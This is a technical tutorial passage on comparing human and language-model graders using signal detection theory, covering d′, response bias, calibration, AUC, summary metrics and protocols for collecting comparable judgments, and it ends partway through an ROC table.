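# Comparing human and model graders fairly when they use different confidence scales

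## Three ways graders can differ: discrimination, response bias and calibration

A grader is a person or an AI system that judges items by scoring them, labelling them or choosing between two of them. Teams that evaluate AI output use human annotators, language models prompted to act as judges, and reward models, which produce a single number for the quality of a response. Often several of these grade the same work, and the team has to decide which to rely on. They seldom share a scale. A person may give marks out of five, a language model a percentage and a reward model a number with no upper limit, and each has its own threshold for calling an item bad.

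Suppose a human reviewer, H, and a language model, A, read the same items and flag the ones they think are flawed. They are exactly equal in their ability to tell flawed items from sound ones, and differ only in that A requires more evidence before it flags. Reference labels from a source independent of both graders determine which items are flawed. H flags 77% of the flawed items and 23% of the sound ones, while A flags 40% of the flawed items and 4% of the sound ones. On a set where half the items are flawed, H is right more often, on 77% of items against 68% for A. On a set where one item in ten is flawed, A is right more often, on 90% of items against 77% for H, even though neither grader's behavior has changed.

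Discrimination is how well a grader's scores separate items that truly differ, whatever scale it uses. Response bias is a grader's tendency to flag items readily or reluctantly, apart from how well it discriminates. For a grader that states probabilities, calibration is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Weak discrimination calls for a better grader, or at least better instructions. Moving the threshold for flagging can fix an unsuitable response bias, and fitting a correction to the stated probabilities can fix poor calibration, both without changing the grader.

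### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology and statistics for decisions based on noisy evidence, separates discrimination from response bias. In this theory, each item gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed items give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so some sound items look more suspicious than some flawed ones. The grader sets a threshold, also called the criterion, and flags every item whose evidence is above it. Sometimes other people can see the evidence a grader uses, as when a psychologist diagnoses every child who scores 10 or more on a checklist, but H's evidence is a private impression.

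In the simplest version of the model, the evidence in each group follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Sound items have a mean of 0 and flawed items a mean of d′ ("d-prime"), so d′ is the distance between the average evidence for flawed and for sound items, in standard deviations. Write k for the threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed items that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound items that it flags. Psychologists call them the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In the model they are

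TPR = Φ(d′ − k)

FPR = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The pair of rates that one threshold produces is the grader's operating point.

Nobody can look inside H and read off d′ and k, but anyone with reference labels can count the two rates, and two rates are enough to recover two unknowns. Let z be the inverse of Φ, the function that turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. Then z(TPR) = d′ − k and z(FPR) = −k. Subtract one from the other and k drops out:

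d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

Averaging the two and changing the sign gives the usual measure of response bias,

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)]/2 = k − d′/2

which is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two means. At c = 0 the grader misses flawed items at the same rate as it wrongly flags sound ones. A positive c means that it flags reluctantly, a negative c that it flags readily. The sign needs checking in every source, because some authors omit the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out. With the minus sign in place, the same two formulas serve for language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which concerns when such models act and when they hold back.

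Grader H has a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.75. Its true-positive rate is Φ(0.75) = .773, its false-positive rate is Φ(−0.75) = .227, and its c is 0. Grader A has the same d′ but a threshold of 1.75, one standard deviation higher. Its true-positive rate is Φ(−0.25) = .401, its false-positive rate is Φ(−1.75) = .040, and its c is 1.0. We can recover each grader's d′ from its two rates alone. For A, z(.401) is about −0.25 and z(.040) is about −1.75, and the difference is 1.5.

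As A's threshold falls from a very high value to a very low one, its true-positive and false-positive rates both rise from 0 to 1. Plotting the true-positive rate (TPR) against the false-positive rate (FPR) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this model, the curve has the equation TPR = Φ(d′ + z(FPR)). The equation doesn't include the threshold, so H and A have the same curve but sit at different points on it. If A lowered its threshold to 0.75, it would have the same operating point as H. Each boundary between neighbouring ratings can also serve as a threshold, so a grader who uses a six-point scale supplies five points on the curve.

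The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses it to one number with a direct meaning: the chance that a random flawed item outscores a random sound one, with ties counting half. The formula takes two lines to derive. The evidence for the flawed item has mean d′ and variance 1, and the evidence for the sound item has mean 0 and variance 1, so their difference is normal with mean d′ and variance 2. The chance that the difference is positive is

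AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

For d′ = 1.5, the AUC is Φ(1.061) = .856 for both H and A, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Given pairs of one flawed and one sound item, each grader would correctly pick the flawed one 85.6% of the time, provided that neither favoured the item in a particular position. Choosing between two items involves no threshold, so A's reluctance does not lower its accuracy on this task.

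The theory grew out of psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces its history to 1860, when Gustav Fechner treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a measurement with random error. Louis Thurstone's scaling of preferences followed in 1927, and in 1954 Tanner and Swets applied the idea to yes-or-no judgments about one stimulus at a time. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox designed the ROC graph the same year. Medicine had meanwhile run into the problem that the theory solves. In 1949, L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Different response biases were part of the reason, and radiologists were then told to read all images with a low threshold first and recheck the positive ones with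 a high threshold. ROC analysis became the standard way to assess diagnostic tests in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Telling a moved threshold from a change in ability

In an example from Wixted, two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces but also calls 16% of the new ones old. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but calls 50% of the new ones old. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish old faces from new equally well, although most readers would conclude from their scores of 84% and 74% correct that the first has the better memory. The second person has a c of −1, which reflects a strong tendency to say "old".

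Confusing a change in discrimination with a change in response bias leads to the wrong remedy. Industrial inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies aimed at declining ability would fail. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes how psychologists test whether their measures separate the two. They keep the people and the stimuli the same, and change the rewards for correct answers or the share of trials that contain a signal. The measure of discrimination should stay the same while the measure of bias changes. d′ and closely related measures pass this test in a very large number of perception and memory experiments. People shift their thresholds in the direction that the rewards favour, though by less than would be best for them.

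Changing a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, can shift more than its threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on three small open models over 168,000 factual question-and-answer trials at seven temperatures. It used the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. The threshold moved as predicted, but the AUC also rose by between .071 and .146 from the lowest temperature to the highest. This happened because temperature also changes which answer the model gives, so the stimulus is no longer fixed. To move only a model judge's threshold, a team can collect its scores once and then vary the cut-off applied to them.

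In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one. The models could always see the review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the recommender's account of its own checking, from no account to a long one that, when the recommendation was flawed, falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement. They also varied whether each review carried a label naming the restaurant it described. Without labels, pooled accuracy fell from .80 to .70 as the accounts grew more elaborate. The graders still caught nearly every flawed recommendation, with a true-positive rate that went from .99 to 1.00, but they rejected more sound ones, and the false-positive rate rose from .39 to .60. Over the same range, d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68 after a dip to 2.25, and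 c went from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the graders' increased readiness to reject.

The readiness to reject is beyond doubt, but the evidence that discrimination held steady is weaker than the figures suggest. When a rate is close to 1, small changes in it produce large changes in z, and at exactly 1, z is infinite. Researchers therefore adjust the counts. This study used the common log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags in each group and 1 to the number of items. With true-positive rates of 99% and 100%, d′ depends heavily on that adjustment. If the underlying true-positive rate had stayed at .995 throughout, the same rise in false positives would mean that d′ fell by about half a standard deviation. Errors hard enough for some graders to miss would have allowed a more precise estimate of d′.

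The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally variable for flawed and sound items. This assumption often fails, and d′ then changes with the threshold. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to detect this, because the formulas have two unknowns and fit the two rates exactly whether or not the assumption holds.

### Calibration, and why ranking says nothing about it

Suppose A states a probability with every item. It is calibrated if, among the items to which it assigns a probability of .80, 80% turn out to be flawed, and likewise at every other value. The model gives the calibrated probability for each amount of evidence x. If π is the prevalence, the share of items that are flawed, Bayes' rule gives

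log odds of a flaw = ln[π/(1 − π)] + d′x − d′²/2

When half the items are flawed, an item with evidence of 0.75, H's threshold, has a .50 probability of being flawed, and an item with evidence of 1.75, A's threshold, has a probability of .82. When a tenth of the items are flawed, these probabilities fall to .10 and .33. Calibration therefore depends on both the grader and the set of items. A model that learned its probabilities on the first set and used them on the second would output .82 where .33 was correct, although its ROC curve would stay the same.

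The ROC curve also stays the same if we replace each score s with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function. A score s exceeds a cut-off t exactly when g(s) exceeds g(t), so each cut-off on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that flags the same items and produces the same pair of rates. The AUC is therefore unchanged too. This makes it possible to compare marks out of five with percentages and reward-model outputs. It also means that the AUC carries no information about calibration. If A squared its calibrated probabilities, it would report .64 for items that are flawed 80% of the time and .25 for items that are flawed half the time, but its AUC would still be .856.

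Bad calibration can then look like response bias. Many users flag any item with a stated probability above .5. On the squared scale, that cut-off corresponds to a true probability of about .71. In the half-flawed set, it gives a true-positive rate of .56 instead of the .773 that the true probabilities would have given, and a false-positive rate of .09 instead of .227. The grader would look strict because of the numbers it reports, though the evidence behind them is unchanged.

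A grader can also be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If half the items in a set are flawed, a grader that gives every item .5 has perfect calibration and an AUC of .5. Cacioli likewise notes that a model with no discrimination can get a perfect score on expected calibration error, a standard measure that averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over bands of confidence.

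Cacioli's real example compares two models answering trivia questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the smaller calibration error (.089 against .112), while Mistral-7B-Instruct had the higher d′ (1.97 against 1.39, in a variant that allows for unequal variances). Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and merely has a more lenient threshold. But the AUCs from the same trials favor Llama, .773 to .713, and Mistral's d′ falls to between 1.45 and 1.59 when the scores are grouped into bands of equal size. Which model discriminates better depends on the measure, so this pair cannot show that the better-calibrated model can be worse at discriminating.

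The separation is plainer among the five restaurant graders. Qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.9 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 94.4 when it wrongly rejected one. Gemma-3-27b was 15.7 points less confident in its wrong rejections than in its correct acceptances. Gemma's confidence could therefore help someone decide which rejections to send to a person, while Qwen's is useless for that purpose. Qwen's confidence fails to discriminate right from wrong verdicts, and recalibration can't fix this because no mapping can separate cases that have nearly the same score. Reliability diagrams and the Brier score, the usual tools for checking stated probabilities, give more detail on these questions.

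### What the usual summary measures mix together

Most comparisons of graders report accuracy, F1, kappa or a correlation. The table gives each of these for H and A on both sets of items. All are calculated from the model, and accuracy and F1 use the rounded rates above.

| Measure | H, half flawed | A, half flawed | H, a tenth flawed | A, a tenth flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .773 | .681 | .773 | .904 |
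| F1 | .773 | .557 | .405 | .455 |
| Cohen's kappa with the reference labels | .55 | .36 | .30 | .40 |
| TPR − FPR | .55 | .36 | .55 | .36 |
| Correlation of evidence with the reference labels | .60 | .60 | .41 | .41 |
| AUC | .856 | .856 | .856 | .856 |

Accuracy, or percent agreement with the reference labels, is π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR). It averages performance on flawed and sound items, weighted by how common each is. H does equally well on both, so the weights don't affect its accuracy. A does badly on flawed items and very well on sound ones, so its accuracy rises as the share of sound items grows. Its score of .904 is still poor, since a grader that never flagged anything would score .900. *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) traces percent correct to Finley, who used it to score tornado forecasts in 1884, and this objection to Gilbert, who noted in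 1885 that a forecaster could score highly by always predicting the more common outcome.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are flawed. In 1,000 items of which 100 are flawed, H catches 77 and wrongly flags about 204, for a precision of .27. A catches 40 and wrongly flags 36, for a precision of .53. In the half-flawed set, precision is .77 for H and .91 for A. Precision falls for both graders as flaws become rarer, but it falls further for H, which flags more freely, and their ranking on F1 reverses. F1 does not count sound items that a grader correctly leaves unflagged, and its value changes if sound items are treated as the "positive" class.

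Cohen's kappa takes the rate of agreement and corrects it for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each flags. Against reference labels, the formula in Swets comes to

κ = 2π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR) / [π + (1 − 2π)q]

where q is the share of all items that the grader flags. Prevalence appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the threshold enters through both rates and through q. So kappa, too, puts H ahead in one set and A ahead in the other.

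The problem is worse when there are no reference labels and the only figure is agreement between the two graders. Even if H and A received identical evidence on every item, they would disagree wherever it fell between 0.75 and 1.75. In the half-flawed set, they would agree on only 72% of items, with a kappa of .44. Two graders that each flagged 7.6% of items at random, the share that A flags when a tenth are flawed, would agree on 86%. Their kappa would be zero, which shows that they agree no more than chance would produce, but the kappa of .44 doesn't show whether H and A differ in their thresholds or in their evidence.

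Adding a constant to all of a grader's scores, or halving every probability it states, doesn't change its Pearson correlation with the reference labels. Correlation therefore misses uniform shifts in strictness and much miscalibration. (On graded scales, a shift in strictness is called severity, and Rasch models estimate it.) Correlation also depends on more than discrimination. It falls from .60 to .41 when flaws become rarer, and it changes when someone stretches the scale unevenly. If the correlation is computed from the flags instead of the scores, it also depends on the threshold. On that measure, H leads by .55 to .44 in the half-flawed set but trails by .36 to .41 in the other.

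That leaves TPR − FPR, which prevalence does not affect. It is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it as the main measure for choosing a language-model judge. They argue that many teams want a judge to measure how much more often one AI system misbehaves than another. If the true rates differ by Δ, the judge's reported rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × Δ. H would shrink a real gap of ten percentage points to 5.5, and A would shrink it to 3.6. In 100,000 simulated contests between three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked a group of AI systems 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

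Wixted takes the opposite view of J and advises against averaging the two kinds of correct answer. On an ROC graph, all points with the same TPR − FPR lie on a straight line, but the curves that researchers observe are bent. J therefore gives different values to points on the same curve, such as H and A. Each view is right for a different question. If the judges' thresholds are fixed and the team will use their flags unchanged, H is the better instrument for detecting differences because it has the higher J. If the question is which judge can better tell flawed from sound, or if the team can move the thresholds, J is misleading because A's lower score reflects a setting that anyone could quickly change.

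In a real case from Collot and colleagues, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second had higher accuracy and F1, but the first had higher balanced accuracy (.81 against .75). Under the signal detection formulas, these rates give a d′ of about 1.7 for the first judge and 1.6 for the second, a gap that chance could easily produce with only 83 violations. Most of the first judge's advantage came from a lower threshold, and the second might have matched it with a different threshold.

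## Collecting judgments that can be compared

The comparison of H and A relied on both graders reading the same items and neither grader supplying the reference labels. Real data often do not meet these conditions. Without them, no later calculation can fully separate the graders' ability from the circumstances in which they worked.

### The same items and the same information

A grader's discrimination depends partly on the items. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, gave 33 language models up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of .889 in applied and professional subjects, but only .485 in natural science, which is no better than guessing. Most of the subject profiles in this study are too noisy to trust, but the confidence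 intervals for these two estimates do not overlap. Two teams that each tested the model on only one of these subject areas would have reached different conclusions about its discrimination.

Every grader should judge every item. If there isn't enough human time for that, graders can judge partly different items, as long as they all judge a common anchor set for relating their scales later. Failed calls can also leave graders with different sets of items. GLM-5 has scores for only 598 of Cacioli's questions because the platform timed out, so a fair comparison with another model would use only those 598.

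The graders also need the same information. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) measured how much this matters. Four open language models wrote treatment recommendations for 16 synthetic patients with type 2 diabetes, some from the case alone and others with curated reference documents, which the researchers expected to improve the advice. The same models then scored all the recommendations on seven questions, including dosing, adverse effects and cost. In one condition, they gave a number from 0 to 100 without a rubric. In the other, they gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each element of a patient-specific rubric that three senior diabetologists had validated, and the researchers converted the points to a score out of 100.

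The average scores for the seven questions were all between 74 and 78 without the rubric, and ranged from 27 to 66 with it. On adverse effects, the score for advice written from the case alone dropped from 69 to 12 with the rubric, while the score for advice written with documents stayed at about 84, so the gap between them grew from 14 points to 72.

A grader who doubled every score would double the gap in points between the two groups without discriminating between them any better. Dividing each gap by the spread of scores within the groups corrects for this, and the published means and standard deviations allow an approximate calculation. On adverse effects, the adjusted gap rises from about 1.1 standard deviations to 5.0 in the rubric condition. On cost, the raw gap more than doubles, from 17 points to 41, but the adjusted gap only rises from 1.4 to 1.7. The adjusted gap is larger in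 the rubric condition on all seven questions, by factors of 1.2 to 4.3, compared with 1.8 to 5.1 for the raw gap.

Some of this improvement may be circular. The documents contained the same decision elements as the rubric, so the graders partly rewarded advice for covering a list its writer had already seen. No clinician scored the recommendations as a check. The response format changed along with the rubric, and Baek and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate the two effects. Still, a study that gives human specialists a rubric and withholds it from the model would largely measure how much the rubric helps.

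How strictly the models graded also depended on the protocol. Without the rubric, Gemma-4 gave scores 11.5 to 14.7 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did. With the rubric, Gemma-4's scores ranged from 7.1 points lower than Qwen-3.5's to 1.1 points higher. Telling the models to be strict rather than lenient lowered scores by 1.3 to 3.5 points without the rubric and by 4.2 to 8.2 points with it. Human and model graders should have the same definition of a flaw and the same evidence, but their instructions can be worded differently, since a person may need a training session where a model needs worked examples.

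### Repeated model calls

A language model can give the same item different scores on different calls. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate the responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70 to 80% of the time, and some did so only 40 to 50% of the time. The protocol also affects this variation. In the diabetes study, adding the rubric raised the standard deviation between repeated runs from 5.7 to 12.6 points for Nemotron but left it at about 3 for Gemma-4.

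Averaging several calls removes some of this noise and so improves discrimination. Suppose that a share r of the variance in A's evidence is noise that changes from call to call. The mean of n calls then has a d′ of

d′ / √(1 − r + r/n)

With r at .3, averaging ten calls raises A's d′ from 1.5 to 1.76 and its AUC from .856 to .893. If H judges each item once, A appears to be the better grader, although the two are equal on single judgments. The fair comparison depends on how the team will use the model. If the team will call it once per item, the test should score single calls and use the repeats to measure their variability. If the team will average ten calls per item, that average is a legitimate grader, but the report should describe it as an average of ten calls.

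Averaging ten calls does not remove a mistake that the model makes every time, so the calls are not equivalent to ten independent graders. Each call should start a new conversation, as in Cacioli's study, so that earlier items cannot influence later ones. People remember what they have just read, so each reviewer should get the items in a different random order. Asking reviewers to judge a few items twice, some days apart, allows their consistency to be compared with the model's.

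### A reference label from neither grader

Many evaluations take the majority verdict of a human panel as the correct answer and then score the panel's own members against it. This gives the members an advantage over any outsider. Suppose three reviewers judge a half-flawed set, each is right with probability p = .773, as H is, and their errors are independent. The majority is right on M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = .869 of the items. A reviewer disagrees with the majority only as the lone dissenter, which means being wrong when both colleagues are right, or right when both are wrong. That happens with probability

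(1 − p)p² + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

so each reviewer agrees with the majority on 1 − p(1 − p) = .825 of the items, five points more than their true accuracy.

Now add a model that is also right with probability .773 and makes its errors independently. It agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which comes to

pM + (1 − p)(1 − M) = .702

The human scores 12 points higher than the model despite being no better, because the human's own vote helped decide which answer counted as correct. The model would have to be right on 94% of the items to match the human's score.

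The remedy is to remove one reviewer from the panel and score both that person and the model against the remaining reviewers. In the example, each now agrees with any one remaining reviewer on p² + (1 − p)² = .649 of the items, and the false lead disappears. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this procedure. It leaves out each annotator in turn and estimates the probability that the model represents the remaining annotators better and the probability that the excluded person does. A statistical test then compares the two probabilities, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the annotators, the procedure counts this as justification for using it in their place. The test includes an adjustment for the costs and benefits of replacing people, so a team that only wants to know which grader is better should set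 that adjustment to zero.

Leaving one person out puts people and models on equal terms, but it still measures agreement with reviewers who make mistakes. A model that was right on every item would agree with a remaining reviewer on only 77% of them. The method also doesn't correct for errors that the reviewers share. If they all learned the same wrong rule, the excluded person scores higher for following it, and a model that doesn't follow it scores lower. Labels from another model have the same weakness. Girrbach and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences as the standard in part of their study, and agreement with GPT-4 may reflect similarity to it as much as good judgment.

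A reference label should therefore come from a source independent of the graders being compared. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, the researchers planted the violations and knew where they were. For code, the label might come from a test suite, and for a forecast, from the eventual outcome. Where only expert opinion is available, the experts should not be on the panel, should have more time or information than the graders, and should not see the graders' verdicts. Sending the experts only the items on which H and A disagree would save money, but every mistake that H and A share would then be counted as a correct answer.

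### Items with more than one defensible answer

Some items have no single correct label. A comment can be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, so a grader who must answer yes or no has to settle something the definition left open. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Two graders might interpret a set of comments the same way and agree that 30% of them could reasonably get either label. If one answered "yes" to all of those and the other answered "no", they would disagree on 30% of the set. This disagreement would come from response bias on ambiguous items, but in the data it would look like a difference of opinion about the comments.

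Instead of making a forced choice, graders can select every answer that could reasonably apply. Guerdan and colleagues call the selected answers a response set. They prove that, under their model of how people answer, response sets can't be determined from forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer fits. Without such instructions, infinitely many patterns of response sets would produce the same forced choices.

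To see whether this matters in practice, the researchers tested nine commercial language models under both kinds of instruction on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. The human data contained only forced choices, so they modeled the missing response sets with one parameter, the probability that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied it over the range they had measured in the models. They then picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with people and checked how well it performed in uses such as filtering comments as people would. Judges picked on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges picked on response sets.

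On the toxicity task, a model's rank depended heavily on the measure used. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eight models, Mistral Small's filtering decisions were the most consistent with the human ones, but it ranked seventh on forced-choice agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced-choice agreement, although its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's. Rankings differed less on other tasks. On one that asked whether a sentence follows from another, the same model ranked first by both Cohen's kappa on forced choices and accuracy in estimating how common an answer was.

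No person supplied a response set in these experiments, so the size of the effect among real reviewers is uncertain and depends on the assumed parameter. When the parameter was no higher than about .2 or .3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole distribution of human and model answers, picked judges almost as good as those picked using response sets. The evidence that graders resolve ambiguity differently is firmer, because the researchers measured this directly in the models. On fluency, the parameter ranged from .10 to .53 across the models.

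The simplest fix is to give graders the missing rule, for instance by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If no rule is possible, graders can select all the answers that apply, though this takes people more effort. A team that already has forced choices can collect both forced-choice and select-all answers on a small subset. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings did almost as well as complete response sets. The source of the reference labels should follow the same rule as the graders, or the test will penalise whichever grader resolves ambiguity differently from that source.

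### Words, numbers and probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict gives only one operating point, so tracing a grader's ROC curve requires graded judgments. People can give these in words, from "definitely sound" to "definitely flawed", or as numbers from 0 to 100. Words are quick to use and put the items in order, but one reviewer's "probably" may mean 60% and another's 85%, so they can't show whether a reviewer is calibrated. Numbers can show this if the instructions define them as probabilities. People tend to round to fives and tens, so they use far fewer than the 101 available categories. But too few categories create ties that can lower the measured AUC. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) summarises earlier research on people, which found that the number of categories affects the reliability and validity of ratings and that the endpoints can bias them.

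Language models can also state a number, but their scores bunch together. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, the better of two responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, while several models gave the worse one between 7 and 8. A longer scale can reduce ties, but it can't add information that the grader doesn't have. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in 43%. On a ten-point scale its ties fell to 27%, and most of the newly separated pairs matched GPT-4's preference. InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell from 69% to 34%, but on both scales it scored GPT-4's preferred response higher about as often as lower. With ties counted as half, it agreed with GPT-4 on 51% of pairs on either scale.

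Some model providers also reveal the probability of each possible answer, which allows a finer score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering 8, a 30% chance of answering 7 and a 10% chance of answering 9. Its most likely score is 8, but its probability-weighted score is

(.6 × 8) + (.3 × 7) + (.1 × 9) = 7.8

If the chances of 7 and 9 were reversed, the most likely score would still be 8, but the weighted score would be 8.2. The mean of repeated samples at a temperature of 1 also estimates the weighted score. Repeated sampling costs more, but it works even when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the model reasons before answering and may reason differently on each call. A third option is to ask the model whether the response is good and record the probability of "yes".

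None of these methods was best for every model. Over ten sets of paired responses, probability weighting raised average accuracy from .76 to .80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from .78 to .82 for Selene-1, but lowered it from .74 to .64 for Qwen3 14B. For Qwen, the probability of "yes" worked best, at .78. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for grading, did not follow the prompts for either method. For the stronger models, weighted scores and stated numbers correlated about equally well with reference ratings of single responses. The probability of "yes" correlated less well because it was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

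The scale affects what a model reports. Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions, and was right on 79% of those. The researchers then tried other ranges and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as a proportion of the separation that the model's ability would allow. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best result for all six models and for a seventh added as a check, and 0 to 5 gave the worst. The gain over 0 to 100 was modest, from .92 to .95 for GPT-5.2 and from .82 to .89 for LLaMA-4 Maverick. A scale from 60 to 100 did much more harm, since the models kept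 reporting values near the top, and GPT-5.2's score fell to .69.

This is weak evidence for making 0 to 20 a standard. The study concerns models' confidence in their own exam answers, not their grading of other work. Its main measure also splits each scale into high and low confidence at 90 or 95% of the range. On the 0-to-5 scale, only the top answer counts as high, while on the 0-to-100 scale, all values from 91 to 100 count as high at the lower cut-off. Some of the differences between scales may come from where the cut falls, and Dai and Wang leave an analysis over all possible cut-offs to future work. Their advice to look at the distribution of scores before interpreting them is still sound. A pilot of 50 or 100 items will usually show whether a grader uses only three numbers.

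Changing the question can affect results even more than changing the scale. Twenty of the models in Cacioli's atlas had also taken a separate test that asked them to keep or withdraw each answer. How well a model's decisions on that test separated its correct answers from its wrong ones was unrelated to how well its stated confidence did so on the exam questions (the rank correlation was .00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence had an AUC of .769 on the exam questions. The two tests also used different items, so the format may not be the only cause. Still, a good result with one format does not guarantee a good result with another.

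### Confidence in a flaw and confidence in a verdict

Graders can take "How confident are you?" to mean either how likely the item is to be flawed or how likely their own verdict is to be right. In the exam studies, models were asked about their own answers, and the confidence figures in the restaurant experiment also concerned the graders' verdicts. Plotting an ROC curve for finding flaws requires the probability of a flaw.

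For a binary verdict, the conversion is simple. If c is the stated probability that the verdict is right,

P(flawed) = c when the verdict is "flawed"

P(flawed) = 1 − c when the verdict is "sound"

A grader who is 80% sure that an item is sound thinks there is a 20% chance that it is flawed. Without this conversion, confidence figures can be useless as flaw scores. Suppose that H reports calibrated confidence in each verdict on the half-flawed set. H is equally confident about clearly flawed and clearly sound items, and because the model is symmetric, the confidence figures have the same distribution for flawed and sound items. Using them directly as flaw scores would give an AUC of exactly .5 instead of .856.

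The conversion only works if c is a probability and can fall below 50%. For example, when an item in the half-flawed set has evidence of 1.25, the probability of a flaw is .68, but A still answers "sound" because its threshold is 1.75. Its confidence in that verdict should be 32%. If the scale starts at 50, or a model never reports confidence below 50%, the conversion gives a flaw probability of .50 or less instead of .68. The label "no confidence" is also ambiguous for a yes-or-no verdict, since it could mean a 50% chance of being right or certainty of being wrong. It is safer to ask directly for the probability that the item is flawed, with 0 defined as certainly sound and 100 as certainly flawed. The conversion also doesn't work for marks out of five, because a grader who is 70% sure of a 3 has not said how the other 30% divides among 1, 2, 4 and 5.

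### The minimum record

The data should have one row per judgment, so ten calls to a model on one item take up ten rows. The table shows what each row needs, with an invented judgment from each grader.

| Field | H | A |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 017 | 017 |
| Grader and version | H | A, with exact model version and settings |
| Date, and call or sitting | 4 May, first sitting | 4 May, call 3 of 10 |
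| Instructions and information given | Version 2, with rubric | Version 2, with rubric |
| Raw response | "Probably flawed" | "Sound, 80" |
| Meaning and direction of the scale | Six categories, 6 = definitely flawed | Probability that the verdict is right, 0–100 |
| Verdict | Flawed | Sound |
| Score, higher = more likely flawed | 5 | .20 |
| Status | Valid | Valid |
| Reference label and its source | Flawed, planted error | Flawed, planted error |

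The raw response and the status field guard against processing errors. In the first version of Cacioli's atlas, the score-extraction software entered 50 whenever it could not find a confidence figure. It did so for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 answers, and the model appeared almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of .530. On the 518 answers with a genuine confidence figure, its AUC was .800. A missing score should stay missing, with the reason noted, and the raw text should stay in the file for checking.

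## Comparing how well graders rank items with ROC curves

Once every grader has scored the same items and those items have reference labels, drawing a grader's ROC curve requires only counting. The signal detection model's normal distributions are used only to smooth the curve or extend it beyond the data.

### From ratings and scores to a curve

Hanley and McNeil (1982) published ratings that illustrate the procedure for a five-category scale. The ratings cover 109 CT images, 51 of them truly abnormal and 58 normal.

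| Rating | Normal images | Abnormal images | FPR at this threshold | TPR at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, definitely abnormal | 2 | 33 | .034 | .647 |
| 4, probably abnormal | 11 | 11 | .224 | .863 |
| 3, questionable | 6 | 2 | .328 | .902 |
| 2, probably normal | 6 | 2 | .431 | .941 |
| 1, definitely normal | 33 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

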